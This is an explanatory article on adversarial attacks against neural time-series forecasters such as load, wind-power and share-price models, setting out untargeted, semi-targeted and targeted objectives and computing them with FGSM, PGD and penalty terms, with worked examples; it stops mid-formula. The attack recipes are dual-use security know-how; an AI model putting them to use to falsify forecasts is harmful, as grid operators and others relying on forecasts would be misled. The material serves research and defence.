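# Untargeted, Semi-Targeted and Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Time-Series Forecasters

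## What does it mean to attack a forecasting model?

An adversarial attack on a forecasting model is a small, computed change to the model's input that alters its forecast in a way the attacker wants. These models predict electricity demand, wind power, share prices or the remaining life of a machine from recent measurements, often together with outside data such as a weather forecast. People use the forecasts to make decisions, such as when to run power stations or replace a machine part. Many of these models are now deep neural networks, which have a weakness that researchers first documented in image recognition, where a change too slight for a person to notice can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Work on this weakness in forecasting is more recent, and Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, still describe it as limited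 compared with the literature on images.

### The forecaster

A forecaster is a trained model that maps a window of past values, and any other inputs, to one or more future values. In the standard formal statement, given by Su and colleagues, a series has $T$ time steps, with $D$ variables recorded at each. The forecaster receives $L$ consecutive steps (the look-back window) and returns the next $H$ (the horizon). To make training data, the modeller slides the window along the series one step at a time, which yields $T-L-H+1$ pairs of an input window and the $H$ values that follow it. A year of hourly readings, with a four-day window and a one-day horizon, gives 8,760 − 96 − 24 + 1 = 8,641 pairs.

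Because the output is a number, statisticians call the task regression; assigning a label is classification. Training consists of adjusting the model's parameters, written $\theta$, to make a loss as small as possible. The loss is a single number that grows with the gap between the forecast and the ground truth, meaning the values that actually occurred. A common choice is the mean squared error. For reporting accuracy, researchers often take its square root, the root mean square error:

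$$\mathrm{RMSE}(\hat y,y)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}(\hat y_h-y_h)^2}$$

RMSE has the same unit as the forecast, and squaring the errors gives large ones extra weight. A four-hour forecast that is off by 1 megawatt every hour has an RMSE of 1. A forecast that is exact for three hours and off by 4 megawatts in the last has the same average error but an RMSE of 2.

A forecasting model's inputs can include more than past values of the quantity it forecasts. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) describes models that forecast electricity load from past load, temperatures, and markers for the weather, the weekday and the hour. The temperatures usually come from an external weather service, so an attacker who cannot access the utility's own records may still be able to alter those temperatures.

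### How an LSTM and a CNN produce a forecast

A recurrent network processes the window one step at a time and carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Plain recurrent networks learn poorly from long windows because the training signal fades as it passes back through many steps. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, counters this with gates, which are learned multipliers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the stored state to keep, how much new input to add and how much to pass on. To forecast several steps, modellers often join two LSTMs. The first, the encoder, condenses the input into a fixed-size array called the context vector, and the second, the decoder, turns that vector into a sequence of outputs. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta, 2024) uses this arrangement to predict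 the remaining life of hard disks. In some designs the decoder also takes inputs about the period ahead, such as predicted wind speeds.

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides filters, which are short rows of weights, along the series and keeps no running state. At each position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and adds up the products, so its output is large where the local shape of the series, such as a sudden rise, matches the filter's. Later layers apply further filters to the outputs of earlier ones. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that uses filters spanning eight, five and three time steps, then averages each filter's output over time and passes the averages to a final layer. That layer returns class probabilities, but in a forecaster it would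 return the $H$ future values. On a weather map, the filters slide across two dimensions, and a single input can hold thousands of numbers.

Anyone who has the parameters of either network can compute the gradient of its output with respect to the input, which shows how far and in which direction the output would move if a given input value rose slightly. Training uses gradients with respect to the parameters instead. Chen and colleagues point out that the modeller adjusts the parameters to shrink the error on fixed data, while the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the data to enlarge the error.

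### The perturbation and its budget

Write $x$ for the original input and $x+\delta$ for the altered one. The model's output on $x$ is the clean forecast, its output on $x+\delta$ is the attacked forecast, and $\delta$ is the adversarial perturbation. Without some limit on $\delta$ the problem is trivial, since anyone can ruin a forecast by feeding in nonsense, and nonsense is easy to spot. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, the largest change allowed to any single input value:

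$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\le\epsilon$$

This is the $L_\infty$ norm, which Su and colleagues call the most common choice. It lets the attacker alter every value, as long as none changes by more than $\epsilon$. Chen and colleagues list alternatives, such as a cap on the number of altered values or on the average change, and say the choice depends on the kind of bad-data check the attacker must get past.

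Small changes to a forecaster's inputs can add up. Suppose a forecaster multiplies four scaled readings by the weights 0.5, −0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 and adds the results. For the readings 0.60, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.80, the forecast is 0.59. To raise it, an attacker with a budget of 0.05 per reading increases the readings with positive weights and decreases the one with a negative weight. The readings become 0.65, 0.45, 0.75 and 0.85, and the forecast rises to 0.66. The increase of 0.07 is the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values, 0.05 × 1.4. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel, and only one of the sixteen possible combinations of plus and minus signs produces the full rise.

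*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples to the way small input changes add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, changing each input by $\epsilon$ can shift the output by $\epsilon mn$, so many tiny changes can produce a large one. The shift does not necessarily grow with $n$, because a model with more inputs may give each of them a smaller weight. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same reasoning to apply. They named LSTMs among the architectures deliberately designed to be close to linear so that they would be easier to train.

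Images offer a more definite reference for setting the budget than time series do. In their best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.007, the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. For time series, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues say they set the budget at 0.1 heuristically, following work on images. *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (Nguyen and Raff, 2018) also uses 0.1, on normalised inputs. On data scaled to a standard deviation of one, that is a tenth of a standard deviation, a change that might be hidden by a noisy sensor's errors but obvious in readings from a precise one. A robustness figure therefore means little without both the budget and the scaling of the data.

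### The threat model

A threat model sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can do. An untargeted attack aims to make the forecast as wrong as possible. A semi-targeted attack aims to make it wrong in a chosen direction or within chosen limits, and a targeted attack aims to make it follow a chosen curve.

The main distinction in what attackers know is between white-box and black-box attacks. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients; Nguyen and Raff also give the attacker the training data. Few real attackers would have this much access, and Chen and colleagues treat the white-box case as a benchmark for judging weaker attacks. A black-box attacker has neither parameters nor gradients, but researchers disagree about what else the attacker knows, so two "black-box" results may rest on quite different assumptions. In Chen and colleagues' study, the black-box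 attacker knows which family of model the utility uses, such as a recurrent network. Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), who studied classifiers in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, allowed the attacker to see only the predicted label.

An attacker without access to the target model's gradients can train a substitute model, either on similar data or on the target's outputs, then compute the perturbation on the substitute and hope that it transfers to the target. The attacker can also query the target with slightly different inputs and estimate the gradient from the changes in its output. Chen and colleagues consider such query access plausible because some companies sell forecasting as a service.

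An attacker's capability covers the budget, the number of queries and, most importantly, which inputs the attacker can alter. The attacker can alter any input feature in Nguyen and Raff's experiments but only temperatures in the load-forecasting study, a much tighter and probably more realistic restriction.

These attacks leave a trained model's parameters alone and alter the data it receives when it makes a forecast, which security researchers call evasion. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the model learns a false relation. A backdoor attack is a form of poisoning after which the model works normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. Poisoning and backdoors require access at a different time and call for different defences, and they fall outside the subject of prediction-time attacks. Krishan and colleagues write of "poisoning" the inputs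 to the training process, but the methods they name are standard prediction-time attacks, and they describe applying them to an LSTM that they had already trained and selected.

### From images to forecasts

Attacks on learned systems predate deep learning, and researchers were already studying attacks on spam filters in the mid-2000s. The work that led to attacks on forecasters starts with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial examples" for deep image classifiers. The paper looked for the smallest change to an image that would make the network return a chosen label, and found changes that were barely visible. Random noise was far less effective. The network still recognised about half of a set of handwritten digits under noise so heavy that people could barely read them. The altered images also often fooled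 other networks, including some trained on different data, and substitute-model attacks depend on this property.

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced that slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. This is the four-reading calculation applied to a network. Later researchers repeated the step in smaller increments, which they called the basic iterative method. Theorists are still studying why networks are so sensitive, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

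Researchers applied these methods to time-series classification in early 2019. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues ran both on 85 public datasets. In one example, a slight change to a spectrograph of Robusta coffee beans made the network classify them as Arabica, which is more expensive. Karim and colleagues attacked neural classifiers and a classical method that compares each series with stored examples. Because the classical method has no gradients to exploit, they trained a neural "student" to imitate it and computed their perturbations on the student.

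Attacks on regression models began slightly earlier. Nguyen and Raff attacked small networks that predicted values such as house prices and the position of a slice in a CT scan, but none of these tasks involved forecasting. Chen and colleagues followed in 2019 with attacks on electricity load forecasters, and believed they were the first to examine the security of load forecasting. Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, then used FGSM and the basic iterative method to attack forecasts of household power use and Google's share price. They tested a CNN, an LSTM and a gated recurrent unit, which is similar to an LSTM but has fewer parameters. They wrote that nobody had yet studied the vulnerability of deep regression models for multivariate time series. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2019 study, whose neural load forecasters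 took temperatures and calendar data as well as past load.

### No boundary to cross

An attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes the predicted label. Mode and Hoque use almost the same definition for forecasters, calling an input adversarial if it is within the budget and its output differs from the original output. This condition is demanding for labels, but nearly any change to the input alters a real-valued forecast, if only in the sixth decimal place, so the definition cannot separate an attack that works from one that fails. The problem does not affect their experiments, because the two methods they ran increase the error within the budget and do not stop at the first difference.

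Nguyen and Raff drew the contrast more carefully. A good classifier should give the same answer after a tiny perturbation, and several provable defences rely on that. A good regression model has to respond, because the quantity it predicts depends on the inputs, but its response should not be out of proportion to the perturbation. They express this through the Lipschitz constant $K$, which bounds how steeply a function can change, so an input change of size $\epsilon$ moves the output by at most $K\epsilon$. For the forecaster with four readings, $K$ is 1.4. A high $K$ is not necessarily a fault, since an accurate model must be steep wherever the true relation is steep.

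A falsified weather feed does not change the weather, so the resulting error is real for anyone who relies on the forecast. But part of that error may come from the model responding correctly to false information, and training could not remove that part without making the model worse at forecasting.

*Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) notes that regression has no natural margins and no formal definition of an attack, and therefore considers only untargeted attacks. That conclusion seems too hasty, because an attacker can name a curve for the forecast to follow even without margins, and anyone can then measure how close the forecast came to it. Regression does require a reference point for the measurement. The attack on the four readings moved the forecast from 0.59 to 0.66. If the value that occurred was 0.55, the attack nearly tripled the error. If it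 was 0.66, the attack made the forecast perfect. In both cases, if the attacker wanted 0.90, the forecast moved less than a quarter of the way there.

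## What does each kind of attack seek, and how is it computed?

A classifier returns one label from a fixed list. An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one. A forecast can be wrong by any amount and in any direction, and an attacker may care about both. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) concluded that the two categories do not carry over directly to regression. In *Targeted Attacks on Timeseries Forecasting*, Govindarajulu, Amballa and colleagues (2023) take the same view of the usual definition of "targeted".

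The lack of a decision boundary also affects how much the attacker changes the input. *Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker facing a classifier needs only the smallest change that crosses the boundary. A very small change may do little damage to a forecast, so an attacker facing a forecaster tries to do as much damage as the budget allows.

An untargeted attacker has no control over how far the forecast moves, and Heinrich and colleagues warn that the result may be so unrealistic that the victim easily recognises it as an error. A grid operator who sees a forecast of full wind output on a calm day, for example, will probably check the data. Some attackers will therefore want a forecast that is wrong but believable, or wrong only upwards. The two categories from classification, untargeted and targeted, do not cover these goals. Accepting any label from a chosen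 group would be roughly equivalent for an attacker of a classifier, but labels usually have no order, so a label cannot be "too high" or "off by no more than 10 per cent".

### The three objectives

Heinrich and colleagues divide attacks on regression models into three kinds. We write $f_\theta$ for the forecaster, $y$ for the ground truth, $\mathcal L$ for the loss and $S$ for the set of allowed perturbations. With a budget of $\epsilon$, $S$ contains every perturbation $\delta$ whose entries all lie between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.

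An untargeted attack makes the loss against the truth as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\ \mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

A semi-targeted attack maximises the same quantity, but only over perturbations whose forecasts satisfy conditions that the attacker has set:

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\ \mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_i\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\le 0,\quad i=1,\dots,k$$

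The general definition also permits conditions that must hold with equality. In their experiments, Heinrich and colleagues require the attacked forecast for each hour $h$ to lie between a lower limit $a_h$ and an upper limit $b_h$. The definition also covers directional attacks. For example, an attacker who wants the forecast too high can maximise the error while requiring every attacked value to be at least as high as the clean one. Heinrich and colleagues put the load-forecasting attacks of Chen and colleagues in this category because those attacks distorted the forecast as far as possible in one direction.

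A targeted attack makes the forecast as close as possible to the adversarial target, $y_{adv}$, a curve that the attacker has chosen:

$$\min_{\delta\in S}\ \mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y_{adv}\big)$$

This last formula does not include the true values, so a targeted attack can succeed completely and still do little harm. It can even improve the forecast if the chosen curve is closer to the true values than the clean forecast was.

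Attackers can draw the target by hand, as Heinrich and colleagues did, or derive it from the clean forecast. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, studied large forecasters pretrained on many datasets and used a simple recipe. If $\hat x_\tau$ is the clean forecast for step $\tau$, the target is

$$y_\tau=a\,\hat x_\tau+c(\tau)$$

With $c=0$, a positive $a$ stretches or shrinks the forecast and a negative $a$ flips it. With $a=1$, setting $c(\tau)=b\tau$ makes the target drift steadily away from the forecast, while a $c$ that is non-zero at only a few steps shifts only those steps. The formula keeps the target related to the original forecast. Zhang and colleagues reason that real attackers would often prefer small systematic deviations, which are hard to notice and can add up to large effects.

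A semi-targeted attack becomes a targeted one if the attacker sets both limits of the band to the same curve $c$. Only the forecast $c$ then satisfies the conditions, and its loss against the truth, $\mathcal L(c,y)$, is fixed, so the attacker has nothing to maximise and only needs to make the forecast equal $c$. The two problems still differ if no allowed perturbation produces $c$, because the band problem then has no solution, while the solution to the targeted problem is the reachable forecast closest to $c$. If the limits are so wide that no reachable forecast touches them, they have no effect and the attack becomes untargeted.

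### Other meanings of "targeted"

Researchers do not agree on these names. Govindarajulu and colleagues describe three attacks and call all of them targeted. The directional attack shifts the forecast up or down, the amplitudinal attack keeps it within a threshold so that, for example, a peak disappears, and the temporal attack does either of these during a chosen period. Under Heinrich and colleagues' definitions, the goals of these attacks are mostly semi-targeted, but the attacks are computed like targeted ones, by constructing a curve and minimising the forecast's distance to it. For the directional attack the curve is $y+\alpha|y|$, where $y$ is the model's output on the clean input and $\alpha$ is $+1$ or $-1$, so the target for a positive forecast is either twice its value or zero. With a small budget, the attack usually cannot move the forecast near such a curve, so the curve only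 sets the direction.

Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, uses "targeted" for attacks on the slope of share-price forecasts. The attacker puts the desired slope into the loss instead of specifying a target curve. Luszczynski argues that an attacker could not realistically draw a new curve for each input, and that a curve made by moving the forecast up or down would leave its trend unchanged.

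Other authors keep the two categories from classification. Krishan and colleagues define a targeted attack as one that makes the model produce an output from a particular distribution. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) presents its attack as targeted, although the attack aims to make the forecast deviate as far as possible, which is the untargeted objective. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) mentions over-estimation, under-estimation and systematic bias as goals specific to forecasting but does not give them their own category. Anyone comparing results across papers has to check the loss, since an attack labelled "targeted" may be any of the three kinds.

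### The untargeted optimum as an upper bound

For a given budget and a given loss, no attack can cause more error than the best untargeted attack. The proof is short. Write

$$E(\delta)=\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

for the error that a perturbation causes, and let $\delta^*$ be the perturbation in $S$ that makes $E$ largest. One exists, because $S$ is closed and bounded and the output of an ordinary neural network varies continuously with its input. A semi-targeted or targeted attacker with the same budget also has to choose some $\delta'$ from $S$. Since $\delta^*$ is the maximum over all of $S$, $E(\delta')\le E(\delta^*)$. The argument works for each input window separately, so it also works for the average over a test set.

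The result depends on using the same loss throughout. Mean squared error and RMSE rank the possible forecasts for a given window in the same order, so the bound covers both, but it does not cover a measure that ranks them differently. For example, suppose one attack puts a two-hour forecast off by 0.3 in both hours, and another puts it off by 0.4 in the first hour and nothing in the second. The RMSE is 0.30 for the first attack and 0.28 for the second, but the second does more harm to a victim affected only by the largest single error.

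The bound also applies to the exact maximum, which nobody can normally compute for a deep network. The standard methods approximate it, and their result is sometimes too low.

All three formulas treat each window separately, although successive windows overlap. With a look-back of 96 hours, one reading appears in up to 96 windows, and an attack computed for each window alone may change that reading by a different amount each time. Su and colleagues criticise methods borrowed from image attacks for neglecting the need to keep these changes consistent. An attacker who must give each reading a single false value has fewer perturbations to choose from, which cannot raise the maximum. The window-by-window bound therefore still holds, but it may overstate what such an attacker could do.

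### A two-hour example

A forecaster with two inputs and two outputs is small enough to solve exactly. Suppose that it multiplies the input by a matrix of weights:

$$\hat y=Wx,\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad x=\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

Each forecast value is twice one input plus the other, so the clean forecast is (0.6, 0.6). The actual values turn out to be (0.55, 0.55), so the clean forecast has an RMSE of 0.05. The attacker may change each input by at most 0.1.

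The allowed inputs form a square, and multiplication by $W$ turns it into a parallelogram of reachable forecasts with corners at (0.9, 0.9), (0.3, 0.3), (0.7, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.7). Squared error is convex, so its maximum over the parallelogram lies at a corner. The RMSE at those corners is 0.35, 0.25, 0.11 and 0.11, so the untargeted attacker raises both inputs by 0.1, which produces the forecast (0.9, 0.9).

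A semi-targeted attacker might want both forecast values between 0.7 and 0.8, perhaps because 0.9 would look suspicious. The worst forecast in that band is (0.8, 0.8), with an RMSE of 0.25. The attacker reaches it by raising each input by 0.067, which leaves a third of the budget unused.

Suppose a targeted attacker wants the forecast (0.9, 0.3), with a high first hour and a low second one. The closest reachable forecast is (0.7, 0.5), which the attacker gets by raising the first input by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1. This forecast is only a third of the way to the target, and its RMSE against the truth is 0.11.

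| Attack | Change to the inputs | Forecast | RMSE against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (0.60, 0.60) | 0.05 |
| Untargeted | (+0.100, +0.100) | (0.90, 0.90) | 0.35 |
| Semi-targeted, band 0.7 to 0.8 | (+0.067, +0.067) | (0.80, 0.80) | 0.25 |
| Targeted at (0.9, 0.3) | (+0.100, −0.100) | (0.70, 0.50) | 0.11 |

The target is out of reach because of the way this model combines its inputs. Subtracting one output from the other gives

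$$\hat y_1-\hat y_2=(2x_1+x_2)-(x_1+2x_2)=x_1-x_2$$

so the gap between the two forecast values always equals the gap between the two inputs. The inputs start equal, and a budget of 0.1 can separate them by 0.2 at most. The target needs a gap of 0.6. The sum of the forecast values, by contrast, is three times the sum of the inputs. A change of 0.1 in both inputs together therefore moves each forecast value by 0.3, while opposite changes of 0.1 move each by only 0.1. The model is three times as sensitive in one direction as in the other, and the attacker has asked for movement in the insensitive one.

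A budget of 0.3 would be enough to reach (0.9, 0.3) exactly. With that budget, the untargeted attacker could raise both values to 1.5, an absurd forecast if the values were wind output as a share of capacity. The targeted attack's error is also low partly because of the chosen curve. If the attacker had aimed at (0.9, 0.9), the targeted attack would have reached it with the original budget and caused as much error as the untargeted one.

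### Random noise

For anything larger than this example, researchers need a method that searches for the perturbation. The simplest one doesn't require the model's parameters or gradients. Heinrich and colleagues draw random numbers from a normal distribution, rescale them to the budget, add them to the input and clip any value outside the valid range of the data. They repeat this 100 times and keep the draw that damages the forecast most. The attacker therefore needs 100 forecasts from the model and something to compare them with.

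Noise is a baseline that any serious attack should beat. In the two-hour example, 100 draws would usually come close to the best corner, but the chance of this falls quickly as the number of inputs grows. In a linear model with 8,500 equally weighted inputs, the number of cells in a 100 by 85 weather map, moving every input by the full budget in the right direction has 8,500 times the effect of moving one. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total is about 92 times the effect of moving one (the square root of 8,500). The best of 100 draws reaches roughly 2.5 times that, which is still less than 3 per cent of the total when every direction is right. Normally distributed noise does even worse, because rescaling it so that its largest entry equals the budget leaves a typical entry at about a quarter of the budget.

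### The fast gradient sign method

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For small changes,

$$\mathcal L(x+\delta)\approx\mathcal L(x)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The sum works like the forecast from four scaled readings, with gradient entries in place of the weights. The attacker therefore gains most by moving each input by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of $g_i$, however large or small $g_i$ is. FGSM does this once:

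$$x_{adv}=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal L(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big)$$

The attacks use the sign of the gradient because the change to each value is capped. If the cap were instead on the overall length of the perturbation, the best small step would follow the gradient itself.

A targeted attacker replaces the truth with the target and the plus with a minus, because the loss now has to fall:

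$$x_{adv}=x-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal L(f_\theta(x),\,y_{adv})\big)$$

In the two-hour example, the gradient of the mean squared error is $W^\top(\hat y-y)$, or (0.15, 0.15). Both components are positive, so FGSM adds 0.1 to each input and reaches the exact untargeted optimum in one step. For the target (0.9, 0.3), the gradient is (−0.3, 0.3). Subtracting its sign raises the first input and lowers the second, which is again optimal.

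FGSM does less well when the best perturbation lies inside the budget, because it always uses the full budget. Suppose the attacker wants a forecast of (0.7, 0.7), a rise of 0.1 from the clean forecast. Both inputs need to go up by 0.033, but FGSM raises them by 0.1 and produces (0.9, 0.9), which is twice as far from the target as the clean forecast was. Govindarajulu and colleagues saw something similar when they tried to cut off an LSTM's forecast of Google's share price at a threshold during a chosen period. The iterative attacks did so, but FGSM pulled the forecast down instead of stopping at the threshold.

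FGSM remains in use because it takes little compute. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues (2026) still treat FGSM and its iterative version as standard baselines, along with a variant that carries momentum from one step to the next.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. This matters for a deep network, whose gradient changes as the input moves. With $x^{(t)}$ as the altered input after $t$ steps, the untargeted version used by Heinrich and colleagues is

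$$x^{(t+1)}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^{(t)}}\mathcal L(f_\theta(x^{(t)}),\,y)\big)\Big\},\qquad x^{(0)}=x$$

The attacker carries it out as follows:

1. Start from the clean input, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Run the forecaster on the current input and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each input value.
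4. Take the sign of each gradient entry, multiply it by the step size $\alpha$ and add the result to the input.
5. Clip every value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original back to the limit.
6. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

Clipping is the projection in the method's name. When the budget caps the change to each value, clipping gives the nearest point inside the budget, but other budgets need other projections. Zhang and colleagues also limit the share of time steps the attacker may alter, and by default they allow changes only to the most recent ones, so their projection has to leave all earlier readings unchanged.

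The attack runs out of steps before using the whole budget if the step size is too small, and jumps past good solutions if it is too large. Heinrich and colleagues take $T=100$ steps of size $\alpha=2\epsilon/T$. They chose the number of steps so that doubling it would not make the attack more successful. With their budget of 0.15, each step changes a value by 0.003, so a value that always moves in the same direction reaches the limit after 50 steps. The other 50 allow for values that have to change direction. Luszczynski uses slightly smaller steps of $1.5\,\epsilon/T$.

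In the two-hour example the step size would be 0.002. The untargeted attack raises both inputs for 50 steps until they reach the limit, after which every further step tries to go higher and the clipping brings it back. For the targeted attack the loss measures distance to $y_{adv}$ and the step goes against the gradient:

$$x^{(t+1)}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x^{(t)}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^{(t)}}\mathcal L(f_\theta(x^{(t)}),\,y_{adv})\big)\Big\}$$

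Zhang and colleagues write untargeted and targeted attacks as a single problem in which the attacker maximises $\sigma\mathcal L$. The sign $\sigma$ is $+1$ for an untargeted attack and $-1$ for a targeted one, and the reference curve also changes with the goal.

Taking the sign of the gradient discards information about how much each input matters. Feng and colleagues avoided this by adapting a method that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had developed against image classifiers. It uses a general-purpose optimiser to minimise the sum of the perturbation's size and the squared distance between the forecast and the target. Their full method, Fre-CW, adds a term that compares frequencies. In a test on readings from an electricity transformer, the average distance between the forecast and the target was 0.358 before any attack. PGD reduced it to 0.262, and Feng's method without the frequency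 term reduced it to 0.210. The sign may not explain the whole difference, because the paper's PGD formula uses the entire perturbation budget as its step size, and smaller steps might have brought PGD's forecasts closer to the target.

### A penalty for leaving the band

PGD has no direct way to enforce conditions on the forecast, since clipping acts only on the input. Heinrich and colleagues therefore build the attacker's band into the loss:

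$$\mathcal L_\lambda=\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x^{(t)}),\,y\big)-\lambda\,\mathcal L_{[a,b]}\big(f_\theta(x^{(t)})\big)$$

The penalty $\mathcal L_{[a,b]}$ is zero when the whole forecast lies within the band and grows with the distance outside it. The attacker follows the gradient of $\mathcal L_\lambda$ upwards, as in an untargeted attack. While the forecast is outside the band, the penalty dominates and the steps move the forecast into the band. Once it is inside, the steps only increase the error against the truth, which moves the forecast towards the edge of the band where that error is largest.

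The weight $\lambda$ has to be large, and Heinrich and colleagues always set it to 1,000. Its effect is easy to calculate for squared errors. Suppose the truth in some hour is $y$ and the forecast value $\hat y$ has gone past a band edge at $b$, on the side away from the truth. The attacker maximises $(\hat y-y)^2-\lambda(\hat y-b)^2$. For $\lambda$ above 1, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat y=b+\frac{b-y}{\lambda-1}$$

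In the two-hour example, $b-y$ is 0.8 − 0.55, or 0.25. A weight of 1,000 lets the forecast exceed the band by 0.25/999, or 0.00025, and a weight of 10 would let it exceed the band by 0.028. With a weight of 1, the formula has no solution because the gain from extra error always outweighs the penalty. The forecast then rises until it reaches the budget limit at 0.9.

When the band shrinks to a single curve, the penalty method is, for practical purposes, a targeted attack. By the same formula, with a weight of 1,000, the attacker's best forecast differs from that curve by a thousandth of the curve's distance from the truth, provided the budget allows the attacker to reach that forecast.

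Sometimes the penalty also has to outweigh the error term in the loss. If the attacker's band ran from 0.3 to 0.4, the error term alone would at first push the forecast up, away from the band, because the clean forecast of 0.6 is already above the truth and raising it increases the error. The penalty's gradient is far larger, so the forecast goes down.

PGD does not settle at the calculated optimum because its steps have a fixed size. Each step changes both inputs by 0.002 and moves the forecast by 0.006. After 33 steps, both forecast values are 0.798, inside the band, and the next step takes them to 0.804, outside it. The forecast then alternates between these two levels. It is at 0.804 after the hundredth step, which gives a final RMSE of 0.254 instead of the exact 0.25. An attacker can get closer by keeping the best input found so far or shortening the steps. Govindarajulu and colleagues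 do both with a modified version of Auto-PGD, a method that adds momentum and halves the step when progress stalls.

### When the attacker does not know the truth

The untargeted formula contains $y$, the actual values over the forecast period, which have not yet occurred at the time of a real attack. Researchers who test a model on past data have these values, and Heinrich and colleagues use them in their attacks. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* treats them as unavailable and uses the model's own predictions instead. Zhang and colleagues do the same in their untargeted attacks, which push the forecast as far as possible from the one the model would have made without the attack.

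The clean forecast is a good substitute for the truth if the model is accurate. Let $e$ be the RMSE between the clean forecast and the truth, and let $D$ be the RMSE between the attacked and clean forecasts. RMSE obeys the triangle inequality, so the attacked forecast's error lies between $D-e$ and $D+e$. An attacker who maximizes $D$ therefore causes an error at most $2e$ smaller than an attacker who knows the truth could cause. In the two-hour example, (0.9, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.3) are both 0.3 away from the clean forecast, so an attacker without the truth has no reason to prefer either. One causes an error of 0.35 and the other 0.25, a difference of exactly twice the clean error of 0.05.

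The substitution also removes the guarantee that the untargeted attack is the most harmful. If the untargeted attack happens to push the forecast to (0.3, 0.3), a targeted attack aimed at (0.9, 0.9) would do more damage. The upper bound still holds for the best attack measured against the truth, but the attacker is no longer solving for that attack.

A more practical difficulty appears at the first step. With squared error measured from the clean forecast, the gradient is

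$$\nabla_\delta\,\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(f_h(x+\delta)-f_h(x)\big)^2=\frac2H\,J^\top\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big)$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. At $\delta=0$ the bracket on the right is zero, and so is the whole gradient, whatever the model. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the input unchanged and PGD, if it starts from the clean input, stays there for all of its steps. Absolute error does not solve the problem. It has a kink at that point, and common software sets the slope at the kink to zero.

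One remedy is to start PGD from a random point within the budget. Aleksander Madry and colleagues included a random start when they proposed PGD in 2017, but Heinrich and colleagues left it out because it made no significant difference in their preliminary tests. Their attacks measured error from the truth, so the gradient at the clean input was zero only if the clean forecast was perfect or the model did not respond to its inputs. Their finding therefore does not support omitting the random start when error is measured from the clean forecast instead.

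In the two-hour example, a start chosen uniformly at random from the allowed square leads to (0.9, 0.9) in 45 per cent of cases and to (0.3, 0.3) in another 45 per cent. In the remaining 10 per cent, the first gradient has one positive and one negative sign. PGD then ends at (0.7, 0.5) or (0.5, 0.7), only 0.1 from the clean forecast, and stays there because every small move reduces the loss. Attackers can make this less likely by trying several starting points and keeping the best result.

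The other remedy is a loss whose gradient does not vanish at the clean forecast. An attacker who wants the forecast too high can simply maximise the sum of its values. Luszczynski's slope attacks work in a similar way. If $m$ is the slope of the forecast and $t$ is $+1$ for a rising trend or $-1$ for a falling one, the attacker minimises

$$c\,e^{-t\,d\,m}$$

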